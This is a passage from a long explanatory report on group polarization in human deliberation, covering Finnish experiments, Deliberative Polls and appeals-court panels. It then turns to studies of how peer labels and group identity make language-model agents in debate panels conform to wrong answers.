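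The like-minded opponents rose by only 0.18 points more than the control group. They clearly did not polarize, but there is little sign that the discussion itself had made them more moderate by the end of the day. Three weeks later their average had risen further, to 6.15, but there is no control figure for that date. Supporters in like-minded groups, by contrast, moved toward the extreme while similar people at home moved toward the middle, so the discussion probably polarized them more than their small shift suggests.

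In the experiment, participants' knowledge of immigration improved about equally in like-minded and mixed groups, mostly on points that the briefing had covered. This counts against one of Sunstein's worries, that like-minded groups reinforce their members' factual errors.

Because all the groups had a moderator and rules, the experiment couldn't show what would have happened without them. A second Finnish experiment, in 2014, made that comparison. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) reports that like-minded groups polarized in free discussion but not when they followed deliberative norms. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed figures from the same experiment.

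Participants discussed the position of Swedish in Finland, where Swedish speakers are a minority and Finnish-speaking pupils have to study Swedish at school. The researchers again used a scale from 0 to 14, with high scores for people favorable to Swedish, and left out those in the middle. They divided 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups, which talked for two hours, either in person or by video. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to groups with rules and a moderator who enforced them. The other groups had no rules, and the moderator only watched.

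| Starting view | Discussion | Participants | Average before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | With rules and moderator | 46 | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Against Swedish | Free | 42 | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | With rules and moderator | 52 | 10.24 | −0.03 |
| For Swedish | Free | 47 | 10.18 | +0.37 |

In free discussion, both sides moved outward, as in Colorado. With rules, opponents of Swedish moved toward the middle and supporters hardly moved. Lindell and colleagues count outward moves as positive for both sides and report an average of +0.31 for free discussion and −0.16 for discussion with rules. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it should affect groups with and without rules equally.

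The shifts are small for a 14-point scale, and the statistical tests are lenient. Lindell and colleagues used one-sided tests and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. Even by that standard, the opponents' outward shift in free discussion was not statistically significant by itself, though the supporters' was. The tests also treat participants as independent, although people in the same conversation influence one another. The contrast between free and regulated discussion is the firmest result, but it still needs to be replicated because the study had so few groups.

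Everyone in this experiment, including those who later polarized, received the same neutral information about Finland's two languages, so providing facts was not enough to prevent polarization. But the information covered history, law and schooling, and did not set out competing arguments as the materials in Fishkin's deliberative polls do.

Rules could prevent polarization without adding anyone to the group. One rule asked participants to put themselves in other people's position and look at things from different angles. An opponent of compulsory Swedish who does this may mention that the language is useful for dealing with the other Nordic countries, an argument they already knew but would not normally have raised among fellow opponents. The argument pool then becomes more balanced. But the rules may also have changed what the group approved of, so that a fair-minded member made a better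 impression than a fierce one. The experiment tested the rules and the moderator together, so it can't separate these explanations.

In a later discussion of their experiment, the Colorado researchers allowed for such results, writing that outside administrators or independent sources of information might dampen or prevent polarization. Whether a like-minded group is likely to polarize therefore depends on how its discussion is run. Comparisons between panels of language models face the same complication, because the panels can differ in their agents' instructions as well as in their models.

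### Supplying the missing arguments

If one-sided arguments cause polarization, adding the missing arguments should reduce it. Xia and colleagues tried this with an assistant built on DeepSeek-V4, a language model. They used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people to create personas, each with a background, an attitude to climate policy and typical arguments. The assistant followed an online discussion, identified which persona's view was missing, and looked up relevant evidence. It then showed the group a card describing the persona and added a counterargument from that point of view.

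Sixteen master's students, in four randomly formed groups, each took part in two 15-minute discussions, one about making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance and the other about expanding wind power in the North Sea. Every two and a half minutes, the chat froze for half a minute while the assistant posted its message. One of the two sessions used a different assistant, which summarized the conversation and pointed out common ground.

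With the assistant that raised missing views, most groups' average attitudes became more moderate. With the assistant that looked for common ground, two of the four groups became more extreme, most noticeably one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. This result makes sense because a summary of what such a group agrees on will mostly repeat the majority's case. The main difference in how individuals responded was that more people kept their original position when the assistant raised missing views. They were no more likely to move against their group's lean than people who used the common-ground assistant.

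Xia and colleagues think the assistant worked mainly by balancing the argument pool, and less by weakening social comparison. They base this on questionnaires in which students rated the assistant that raised missing views 5.17 on average for its effect on the arguments, and the other assistant 3.98. For effect on social comparison, such as making it easier to disagree with the dominant view, the averages were 4.50 and 3.86. But the students could see that one assistant was producing new arguments, so they would probably have rated it higher on arguments anyway, and their ratings don't establish that the arguments were what affected their attitudes.

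Xia and colleagues studied only four groups, ran no significance tests on the shifts, and call their findings descriptive. Every session had an assistant, so the experiment can't show how either of its two interventions differs from ordinary discussion. Because the researchers formed the groups at random, not all of the groups were like-minded to begin with.

A test of an earlier tool of this kind shows at least that groups will take up arguments from an absent party. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used the tool at an assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. The tool often generated a persona of a local small-business owner worried about costs, and several groups then asked a panel of experts about small businesses. Fulay and Roy asked the students about their impressions and their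 empathy for people who disagreed, but did not measure polarization.

One student in that assembly warned that artificial personas could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and suggested that the tool just raise the missing points. Testing that suggestion would also be a useful experiment. Xia and colleagues' assistant gave groups a new argument with a description of somebody who held it, so students learned of another position as well as another reason. If the same arguments worked equally well without the persona, that would be much better evidence for the argument-pool explanation than the questionnaires are.

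## What happens in human groups with opposing members

Xia and colleagues' assistant supplied arguments from people outside the group. A more obvious way to balance a discussion is to include people who disagree. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, doing so brought the two sides closer, but only because the opponents of immigration changed their views.

Groups split about evenly between opposite sides of a question also provide a test of why groups polarize, because the argument-pool and social-comparison accounts make opposite predictions about them. Vinokur and Burnstein formed such groups in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, published in 1978 as *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*.

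Suppose two town councillors rate a tram line +1 and two rate it −1. According to the social-comparison account, each tries to be slightly more extreme than the others on their own side. The supporters therefore move to +2 and the opponents to −2, and the gap between the sides grows from 2 points to 4.

The argument-pool model predicts that the gap will close. Suppose all four councillors know one argument for the line and one against it. Each supporter also knows a favorable argument that nobody else has thought of, and each opponent knows a private objection. A supporter therefore starts with two arguments for and one against, and an opponent with one for and two against. Once they have told each other everything, all four know three arguments for and three against, and they all stand at 0. They converge because each has heard one new argument for their own side and two for the other.

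Vinokur and Burnstein found "massive" depolarization and a comparatively small amount of ordinary group polarization. Both can happen in the same group. Suppose three supporters start at +3 and three opponents at −1, so the group's average is +1. If the supporters end at +2 and the opponents at +1, the gap between them has shrunk from 4 points to 1 (depolarization), while the average has risen to +1.5 (polarization).

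This is strong evidence against the idea that people in a mixed group try to outdo their own side. It is weaker evidence against social comparison in general, because members might moderate their views to win the approval of everyone present. But defenders of this explanation would need to specify in advance whose approval people will seek, because otherwise it could fit any result.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

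In research Sunstein describes, opposed subgroups depolarized less on more familiar topics. People moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies. They moved a moderate amount on matters of taste, such as whether basketball is better than football, and least on well-known public questions, such as capital punishment.

The argument-pool model can explain this. Most people have already heard the main arguments about capital punishment, so their opponents have little new to tell them. If they still disagree, they must be weighing the same arguments differently. Suppose the four councillors all know the same three arguments for the tram line and three against. The supporters count each favorable argument as one and a third and each objection as one, and the opponents do the reverse. They again start at +1 and −1, but they stay there because nobody hears a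 new argument in the discussion.

Regression to the mean could also produce a similar pattern, because people asked about the altitude of Sodom are mostly guessing, while opinions on capital punishment are steadier. The difference between topics is therefore weaker evidence for the argument pool than the direction the subgroups moved in.

### When one side has more members

Many mixed groups are unevenly split, and Sunstein expects them to polarize too, as long as the group as a whole leans one way. The tram example gives the same result. In each row of the table, every councillor knows the common argument on each side, plus one private argument for their own side.

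| Members | Average at start | Pool after discussion | Everyone ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 supporters | +1 | 5 pro, 1 con | +4 |
| 3 supporters, 1 opponent | +0.5 | 4 pro, 2 con | +2 |
| 2 supporters, 2 opponents | 0 | 3 pro, 3 con | 0 |

A single dissenter can reduce a group's polarization without preventing it. Replacing one supporter with an opponent halves the final score, but the group still ends up more extreme than any member was at the start, and even the opponent changes sides.

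A wide range of opinion is not enough either. Sunstein describes a study of punitive damages, the sums that juries award to punish a defendant, with 3,000 people in 500 deliberating groups. How far a group shifted depended on its median member's judgment before deliberation, not on how far apart the members' judgments were. This does not rule out a benefit from opposing members, because people can differ widely without being on opposite sides. For example, if six people rate nuclear power at 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, their views vary widely but none of them is against it.

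The same study found that discussion can favor one side regardless of how many people are on each side. Groups that wanted to award anything generally raised the award above their median member's figure, whether the award was low or high. Sunstein thinks people who want a higher award against a company have an easier case to make, since they can talk about deterring others or sending a signal. If one side's arguments are generally more persuasive, putting equal numbers of people on each side will not produce a balanced discussion.

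### When opinions match a visible group

The tram example also assumes that people weigh their opponents' arguments as heavily as their allies'. They may not if they see their opponents as members of another group. Van Knippenberg and Wilke (1988), in *Social categorization and attitude change*, tested what happens when a difference of opinion coincides with a visible difference between people. They predicted that the two sides would move apart, and that people with the same mix of opinions but no visible difference would converge.

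The first experiment divided participants by sex. Participants moved away from the other sex's position only if their own group had started as the more extreme of the two. Without the division, people conformed. The second experiment set the groups against each other, and they moved apart strongly regardless of how much they had differed at the start. Participants who were not divided kept their original positions instead of moving toward the overall average. Hiding a division may therefore stop people from moving apart without bringing them together.

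A small change to the tram example produces all three outcomes. Suppose each councillor counts an ally's new argument in full, but multiplies each new argument from the other side by a weight *w*. A supporter then has three arguments for the line, one common objection, and two new objections worth *w* each, and so ends at

3 − (1 + 2*w*) = 2 − 2*w*.

| Weight given to the other side's new arguments | Supporters end at | Opponents end at | Gap (2 at the start) |
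|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | +2 | −2 | 4 |

If the councillors discount the other side's arguments by half, the discussion leaves their positions unchanged. If they discount them any further, the two sides move apart, even though everyone has heard a balanced set of arguments. Van Knippenberg and Wilke did not measure how much their participants discounted the other group's arguments, and the participants may have moved apart because they wanted to differ from that group. But the calculation shows that the argument-pool model is compatible with their result if trust depends on who is speaking.

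People have several reasons to discount in this way. Sunstein and Hastie note in their Chicago Booth excerpt that someone who thinks a group is systematically wrong may take its support for a claim as a sign that the claim is false. People also have little to lose socially by rejecting what an outsider says, whereas they can lose a lot by rejecting an ally's argument.

This matters when group members have labels, such as a party or an employer, and perhaps also when agents can see one another's model names. A label is most likely to divide a group when it predicts what people think. If there are men and women on both sides of the tram question, a councillor can't dismiss the other side's objections as typical of the other sex.

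### Judges on mixed panels

US appeals judges are known in their profession by the party of the president who appointed them. They usually decide cases in panels of three, and courts assign them to panels at random. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) used this as a natural experiment. Because assignment is random, a difference between how judges vote on one-party and mixed panels is probably due to their colleagues.

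According to Chicago Booth, Democratic appointees voted far more liberally on sex discrimination, the environment and workers' rights when they sat only with other Democratic appointees than when the panel included a Republican appointee. Republican appointees likewise voted far more conservatively when they sat only with other Republican appointees. In many areas of law, the appointing party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own appointing party. A *Book Review* of a later book on the subject puts the number of decisions examined at 6,408, a much larger body of evidence than any of the laboratory experiments.

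Two exceptions were abortion and capital punishment, where judges voted along party lines regardless of who sat with them. This fits the laboratory finding that opposing subgroups move least on capital punishment. Judges have presumably thought about both issues for years, so a colleague is unlikely to raise an argument they haven't considered.

The figures compare one kind of panel with another, so they can't show how much one-party panels make judges more extreme and how much mixed panels make them more moderate. They also record votes, not beliefs. An outnumbered judge may join the majority because writing a dissent takes work and doesn't change the outcome, which would be public compliance rather than persuasion. That explanation doesn't work as well for the two judges in the majority, who can win without their colleague's vote. If they also vote more moderately, the third judge must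 be giving them some reason to.

Some judges seem less affected by their colleagues than others. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026) reports that President Trump's appointees vote more conservatively than other Republican appointees, and that the gap widens when more Democratic appointees are on the panel. The gap probably widens because the other Republican appointees moderate their votes more when they sit with Democratic appointees. Even so, panels with Trump appointees did not produce more conservative outcomes than panels with other Republican appointees.

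### Deliberative Polls

The fullest evidence on ordinary citizens comes from Fishkin's Deliberative Polls. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing materials, and randomly assign them to small moderated groups. Participants question a panel of experts between discussions, and they report their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after deliberating. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues combined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601.

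The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.022 toward the middle. In a group of 20, five people could produce this shift by each moving a little less than a tenth of the scale. Groups converged in 59.5% of cases, but only slightly.

Individual participants did change their answers, by 0.203 on average, although some of that change is the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer a question twice. The changes went in different directions and largely canceled out. Luskin and colleagues also found that groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time. This somewhat eases Sunstein's concern that mixed groups ignore people of low status, at least when a moderator is present.

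Sunstein attributes the absence of polarization mainly to the briefing materials. If a large majority of a group starts with the same view, the materials give those members more new arguments against it than for it, and the majority tends to shrink. In a British poll on crime, for example, the proportion who thought stiffer sentences were effective fell from 78% to 65%. But opinions did not always become more balanced. In one poll, average support for spending more on education rose from 2.71 to 2.85 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

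Deliberative Polls differ from ordinary discussions in other ways, so the evidence can't isolate the effect of the materials. Sunstein also mentions the moderators, the diverse membership and the lack of a group vote. Luskin and colleagues emphasize that participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and that moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer. A participant who says "I'm against the tax", instead of arguing that it would hurt small firms, mainly tells the others her position, which they may then conform to.

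### Reasons, novelty and changes of mind

Averages can also hide large changes in individual opinions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether discussion changed how participants ranked relative to one another in their support for a proposal. For example, if Anna supported it more than Ben did before the discussion, they checked whether she still did afterward. The order stays the same when everyone moves toward the middle by the same proportion, as they might from conformity, but it changes if some supporters develop doubts while some skeptics are won over.

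They applied this to an online Deliberative Poll about the metaverse, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group that only answered the questionnaires. Judging by their figures, about 38% of pairs had switched order on the median question after deliberation, compared with about 35% in the control group. The difference is small, but it appeared on 69 of the 71 questions. Most of the reordering would evidently have happened without deliberation, because people's answers are unstable.

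Opinions also became more spread out on 39% of the questions after deliberation, compared with 3% in the control group. In a later poll about generative AI, this happened on 9% of questions. People can end up further apart after hearing both sides, even with balanced materials and a moderated discussion.

To find out what was persuading people, Goyal and colleagues analyzed a third poll, with 617 participants in 116 groups at 38 US colleges and universities. Language models rated 6,232 statements from the discussions for whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified their point, and how novel they were. Groups moved toward the side that their members argued for. An increase of one point in average support, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor), was associated with a shift of 1.60 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. The shift was 1.19 points among people who had said nothing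 about the proposal, so people did not have to argue for a side themselves to move toward it.

This link was stronger where statements were better justified. When the average justification was one point higher on a five-point scale, the shift associated with each point of support rose from 1.60 to about 2.07. The novelty of the statements made no detectable difference.

The result for novelty is only weak evidence against the argument-pool model, in which only arguments new to the listener can shift opinions. The ratings measured whether a statement was new to the discussion. Everyone had read the same briefing, so even the first person to raise a point may have been telling the others something they knew. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect almost as large as that of justification. Justification was itself defined narrowly, since a statement scored well if it included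 examples or anecdotes, whether or not they made a good argument.

The study was observational, so the statements may not have caused the shifts. If the briefing had won over a group's members, they would both speak in favor of the proposal and report more favorable opinions afterward. But Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event and found a similar result. Well-justified arguments that participants addressed directly to one another consistently predicted changes of opinion.

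*Silent minority* tested the effect of novelty directly. Participants read nine pieces of information about Donald Trump, six of them unfavorable, and then joined an online chat with a mostly anti-Trump group. The other members, who were working for the researchers, discussed either the information the participant had just read or information new to the participant. The results did not support the premise that unshared arguments have the advantage. However, Trump is a very familiar topic, and the argument-pool model predicts little movement on such topics. Still, together with the findings on justification, the results suggest that adding a person with unfamiliar views to a group may achieve little unless that person can justify them.

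### When diversity works

Opposing members are most likely to moderate one another when neither side clearly outnumbers the other and each knows arguments the other has not considered. Choosing people with different backgrounds does not guarantee this. Four councillors from four countries may all favor a tram line for different reasons. Sharing those reasons then gives each of them more arguments for it and makes the group more extreme.

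Members must also be willing to change their minds. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 3,000 people read arguments by ordinary members of the public against their own views on immigration, climate or transgender rights. About 30% of these attempts at persuasion succeeded and about 11% backfired. Because most attempts failed, a real group will rarely reach the complete agreement of the tram example.

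How people argue also makes a difference. Wippell's *What Drives Polarization?* summarizes experiments in which Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu used a language model to write counterarguments tailored to each participant. Whether these counterarguments divided people further depended partly on how they were argued. A moderator who keeps a discussion civil may therefore help a mixed group as much as the choice of its members does.

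Diversity works best when disagreement doesn't follow a group boundary that members can see and care about, because members are then more likely to judge an argument on its merits. The judges show that people can moderate each other even when they know each other's party, but judges work under unusual conditions. They are professionals who must hear lawyers for both sides, decide the case together and sit with the same colleagues again.

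## How the name on an answer changes what a model does with it

Van Knippenberg and Wilke found that a visible division between people changes how they respond to disagreement. Researchers can test the effect of identity more directly in language models, by changing only the label on an answer. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. One hides from agents which of two answers is their own, and the other varies whether an agent's peers appear to belong to its own group.

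### Own answer or a peer's

Choi and colleagues ran their debates with and without labels, using five agents that shared one model and had no special roles. Each agent saw its own earlier answer and one peer's. The labeled version introduced the first as the agent's most recent opinion and the second as coming from other agents. The anonymous version called them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and showed them in random order.

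The analysis covers only the cases where the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and Obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. If an agent switches in 60 of 100 disagreements, keeps its own answer in 30 and picks a third answer in 10, its Conformity is 0.6, its Obstinacy is 0.3, and the gap between them is 0.3.

A gap like this doesn't yet show that the label did anything. The agent may have been guessing, and may have found the peer's answer more plausible once it saw it. To separate the two possibilities, Choi and colleagues model the agent as holding some amount of belief in each possible answer. The chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of its total belief. When the agent reads the two answers, it adds a weight *s* to its belief in its own answer and a weight *p* to its belief in the peer's.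 If it previously had belief *a* in its own answer and *b* in the peer's, and its total belief after the update is *T*, then

Conformity = (*b* + *p*) / *T*

Obstinacy = (*a* + *s*) / *T*

and subtracting the second from the first gives

Gap = (*b* − *a*) / *T* + (*p* − *s*) / *T*.

The first term is the belief difference, which reflects how plausible the agent already found each answer. The second is the identity bias, which is zero if the agent gives both answers the same weight.

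Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 3 in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. With labels, it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's, so it ends with 4 and 5. The gap is 1/9 in the peer's favor, even though the agent started out preferring its own answer. Without labels, it can't tell which answer is its own, so it has to weight them equally. If it adds 2 to each, it ends with 5 for its own answer and 4 for the peer's, and the gap is −1/9.

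The Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, here 2/9. A positive IBC means the labels tilt the agent toward its peer, and a negative one toward itself. In the example, the IBC exactly equals the identity bias because the two weights add up to 4 in both versions. If hiding the labels also made the agent give both answers less weight, 1 each, the IBC would be about 0.25 instead of 0.22. It would still measure the effect of changing the prompt, but would no longer exactly equal the difference between the two weights.

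### How much the labels mattered

Choi and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions, medical exam questions, school mathematics, and a task that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The IBC was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The medical questions, which come from a benchmark called MMLU, produced the largest value:

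| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | IBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

With labels, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%.

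We should expect an even split without labels. Both answers come from the same model, so chance determines which one the agent wrote, and on average neither deserves more trust. An agent that sides with its peer four times out of five is therefore giving the peer more credit than the answers warrant.

Across all 20 combinations, the gap without labels ranged from −0.157 to 0.111. Choi and colleagues report no margins of error, but this gap should be zero on average, so its spread gives a rough idea of how much the figures can vary by chance. Seven of the 18 positive coefficients are 0.1 or smaller, and none of those would mean much alone. But chance is a poor explanation for 18 of the 20 being positive, or for values above 0.5.

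Both exceptions to the common pattern of deferring to peers came from Mistral-7B. Its IBC was nearly zero on the medical questions and −0.145 in mathematics. In mathematics with labels, the model kept its own answer in 53.5% of disagreements and adopted its peer's in 23.3%.

The labels also did more harm than good. When Choi and colleagues hid them on the medical questions, Qwen-32B switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one only 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed in the three models they checked. Hiding a label gives the agents no new information about the question, so there was no general reason to expect accuracy to improve.

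In one of their examples, an agent switched to its peer's answer even though the peer's argument supported the agent's original one. The question described a seven-month-old baby who drinks formula made from cow's milk and has had persistent diarrhea since an intestinal infection. The agent correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued that the baby probably couldn't digest milk sugar, but picked fructose intolerance, which that reasoning did not support. With labels, the agent repeated its case for lactase shortage, noted the peer's point about milk, and changed its answer to fructose intolerance. Without labels, an agent given the same two texts kept the right answer.

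### What else differed between the prompts

The anonymous prompt removes the labels and also randomizes the order of the two answers. The ordinary prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's second. If a model gives more weight to the answer that comes last, some of the IBC is an effect of position.

Both prompts then ask the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. In the ordinary prompt, this request follows the other agents' opinions, so a model could reasonably read it as an instruction to revise its answer in light of theirs. In the anonymous prompt, the same words refer to both answers. Mistral's results show that the prompt doesn't push every model toward its peer's answer, but a version with random order and identical instructions would give a cleaner estimate.

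The labels also never include a model's name. They distinguish an agent from its peers but don't show whether the peers run on the same model or a different one.

In an appendix on "heterogeneous agents", Choi and colleagues gave agents five different roles (doctor, psychologist, mathematician, programmer and general assistant), but the agents in each panel still ran on the same model. On the medical questions, the IBC fell from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B, from 0.200 to 0.122 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B. This is mild evidence that varied roles reduce the labels' influence, but it isn't evidence about panels that mix models.

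Most panels show an agent several peers at once, and the paper is inconsistent about how this affects the bias. Its main text states that the bias can compound as peers are added, but its appendix reports that for Qwen-7B the IBC was lower on all four tasks when four peers disagreed with the agent than when one did. The lower figure makes sense because four answers outweigh one even if the agent gives each the same weight. The agent therefore already switches often without labels, so labels can't increase switching as much. The lower IBC doesn't mean that agents in larger groups are more independent, because it leaves out any deference to sheer numbers, which may be the larger problem. The IBC was consistently higher in a second round of debate than in the first.

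### Own group or another group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted Asch's experiment to find out if it matters whether the majority belongs to the model's own group. They tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks. One was a text version of Asch's line comparison, and the others were questions of fact and reasoning, including logic puzzles.

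Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, after the answers of seven other participants who had all chosen the same wrong option. These participants were scripted, like the actors in Asch's conformity experiments, and each gave a letter without reasons. The experiment measured how often the model switched from its correct answer to theirs.

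Soffer and colleagues divided the participants in three ways. In the first, they assigned the model to Group Blue and labeled each peer Blue or Green, without explaining what the colors meant. In the second, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and labeled the peers as AI assistants or humans. In the third, they told it which model family it belonged to and labeled the peers as members of that family or as OpenAI's GPT models. With no groups, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

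| Division | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, conformity rose by about 3 points when the majority came from the model's own group and fell by almost 6 points when it came from the other group. Both changes are statistically significant.

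The third division matters most for panels with visible model names, but its results are less consistent. Conformity fell by a clearly significant 6.4 points when the majority consisted of GPT models. It rose by 3.1 points when the majority came from the model's own family, but this increase was not significant. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time with no group labels and less often under every label. Excluding that model raises the same-family increase to a significant 4.4 points, but this is weak support because it depends on dropping a model after seeing the results.

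Comparing the two labeled conditions is more informative than comparing either with the condition without groups. The condition without groups lacks both the labels and the sentence telling the model which group it belongs to, and that sentence might change the model's behavior by itself. The conditions with a same-family majority and a GPT majority both include the sentence and differ only in the peers' labels. Conformity differs between them by 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 to 12.1. The label therefore matters a good deal, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from extra trust in the model's own family and how much from distrust of the other.

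GPT was also the only outside family, so the models may have responded to that name in particular rather than to the fact that it wasn't theirs. Using names from several outside families, and testing GPT models too, would show which.

The color groups produced the largest drop in conformity, which is harder to explain by reputation because nobody has reason to think that Group Green is bad at logic puzzles. Swapping the colors changed the results by less than a percentage point.

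Human majorities, by contrast, had about as much influence as participants with no label. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to defer to humans, or that models already treat unlabeled participants as human. If the second is true, the unlabeled condition isn't neutral, which is another reason to compare the labeled conditions directly.

All 12 models are small or medium-sized by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. The larger models solved more of the questions alone and rarely had conformity rates above 20%. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so they probably conform less on these questions, though they may still defer on questions near the limit of their ability.

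### The human version

Soffer and colleagues modeled their experiment on the work of Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, who designed three experiments on people around the idea of self-categorization (*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, 1990). Soffer and colleagues report that in the Asch-style experiment, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

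The 32% baseline may come from Asch, since Soffer and colleagues give the same figure for his original subjects, and Abrams and colleagues mention no condition without groups in their abstract. The difference between 58% and 8% doesn't depend on the baseline.

That difference of 50 points is much larger than the models' 9, but human results vary widely. In *Peer influence*, 24 people judged numbers of dots, and their judgments matched those of their own group 67.8% of the time and those of another group 65.4% of the time. The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 repetition of Asch's experiment with 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which also found more conformity when the majority came from the subject's own group.

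Abrams and colleagues also varied whether subjects answered in public or in private. In private, subjects' own group influenced them less and the other group influenced them more, so some of the difference between the groups came from what people were willing to say in front of others. But subjects also reported feeling less certain when members of their own group contradicted them than when outsiders did. This is reasonable, because people who are like you in other ways should see the same line you see, whereas disagreement with outsiders is easier to explain away.

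### One correct peer

In Asch's experiments, most subjects stopped following the majority when a single other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues repeated this by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. That peer had either the same label as the majority or the other one. They ran every condition twice, with the model either answering by letter alone or explaining its reasoning first.

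| Wrong majority | Correct peer | Letter only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Own group | From own group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Own group | From other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other group | From own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Other group | From other group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

When the models answered by letter alone, a correct peer with the same label as the majority made almost no difference, but a correct peer from the other group made them more likely to adopt the majority's wrong answer. With a wrong majority from their own group, the models adopted its answer 16.7% of the time if nobody dissented and 21.4% if an outsider gave the right answer. This increase appeared in all three group divisions, including the one in which a lone human contradicted a majority of AI assistants.

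A language model that simply gave less weight to outsiders would not produce this result. Suppose that, in Choi and colleagues' model, an agent has a belief of 35 in the right answer and 0 in the wrong one, and that each of seven peers from its own group adds 1 to the wrong answer. The agent will then conform 7 times in 42, or 16.7% of the time. If an outsider with the right answer replaces one of the seven, conformity should fall to 6 in 41, or 14.6%, even if the agent ignores the outsider completely. Giving the outsider any positive weight would lower it further.

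Something else has to change to reach 21.4%. The outsider's support could count against the right answer, much as people may reject a claim because a group they distrust endorses it. Or the outsider's presence could make the others look more like a group, in which case each of their answers would need a weight of about 1.6 instead of 1. The second possibility fits self-categorization theory better, since in that theory people think of themselves as a group mainly in contrast to another group. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

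Even when peers have no group labels, a single dissenter reduces conformity less in these models than in people. With one correct peer, average conformity was 14.1%, about the same as without one. Five of the 12 models conformed more. The four largest conformed slightly less and kept improving with each additional correct peer, while the smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until correct peers nearly outnumbered incorrect ones.

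### Reasoning before answering

Asking the models to explain their reasoning first halved conformity in the condition without groups, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and shrank most of the label effects. With reasoning, neither kind of majority produced conformity significantly different from that condition's, and the outsider's correct answer no longer backfired on average. The clearest remaining effect of a correct peer was that a peer from the model's own group weakened the influence of a wrong majority from the other group.

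Models still favored their own group when they reasoned, so Soffer and colleagues overstate the result when they describe reasoning as neutralizing that preference. The models conformed to their own group 8.1% of the time and to the other group 5.6% of the time, a statistically significant difference in the paper's direct comparison. For model families, the figures were 8.1% and 4.7%, which also differ significantly.

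Reasoning does not reliably protect a panel either. Choi and colleagues' agents all had to reason step by step before answering, and the labels still affected them strongly. The agent that switched to fructose intolerance had first written out a correct diagnosis. The two designs differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that a bare letter contains no argument for a reasoning model to consider, while a peer's page of plausible argument may persuade it.

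### Trusted sources and fellow members

Soffer and colleagues also tried labels that concern trust more directly. They described the peers as AI systems that either had or had not passed a safety audit or safety training, and told the model nothing about its own status. The models conformed to a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it had the credential and 6.2% of the time when it didn't. The credential affected the models more than most group labels did, even though it has little to do with skill at logic puzzles and the models had no group of their own to favor.

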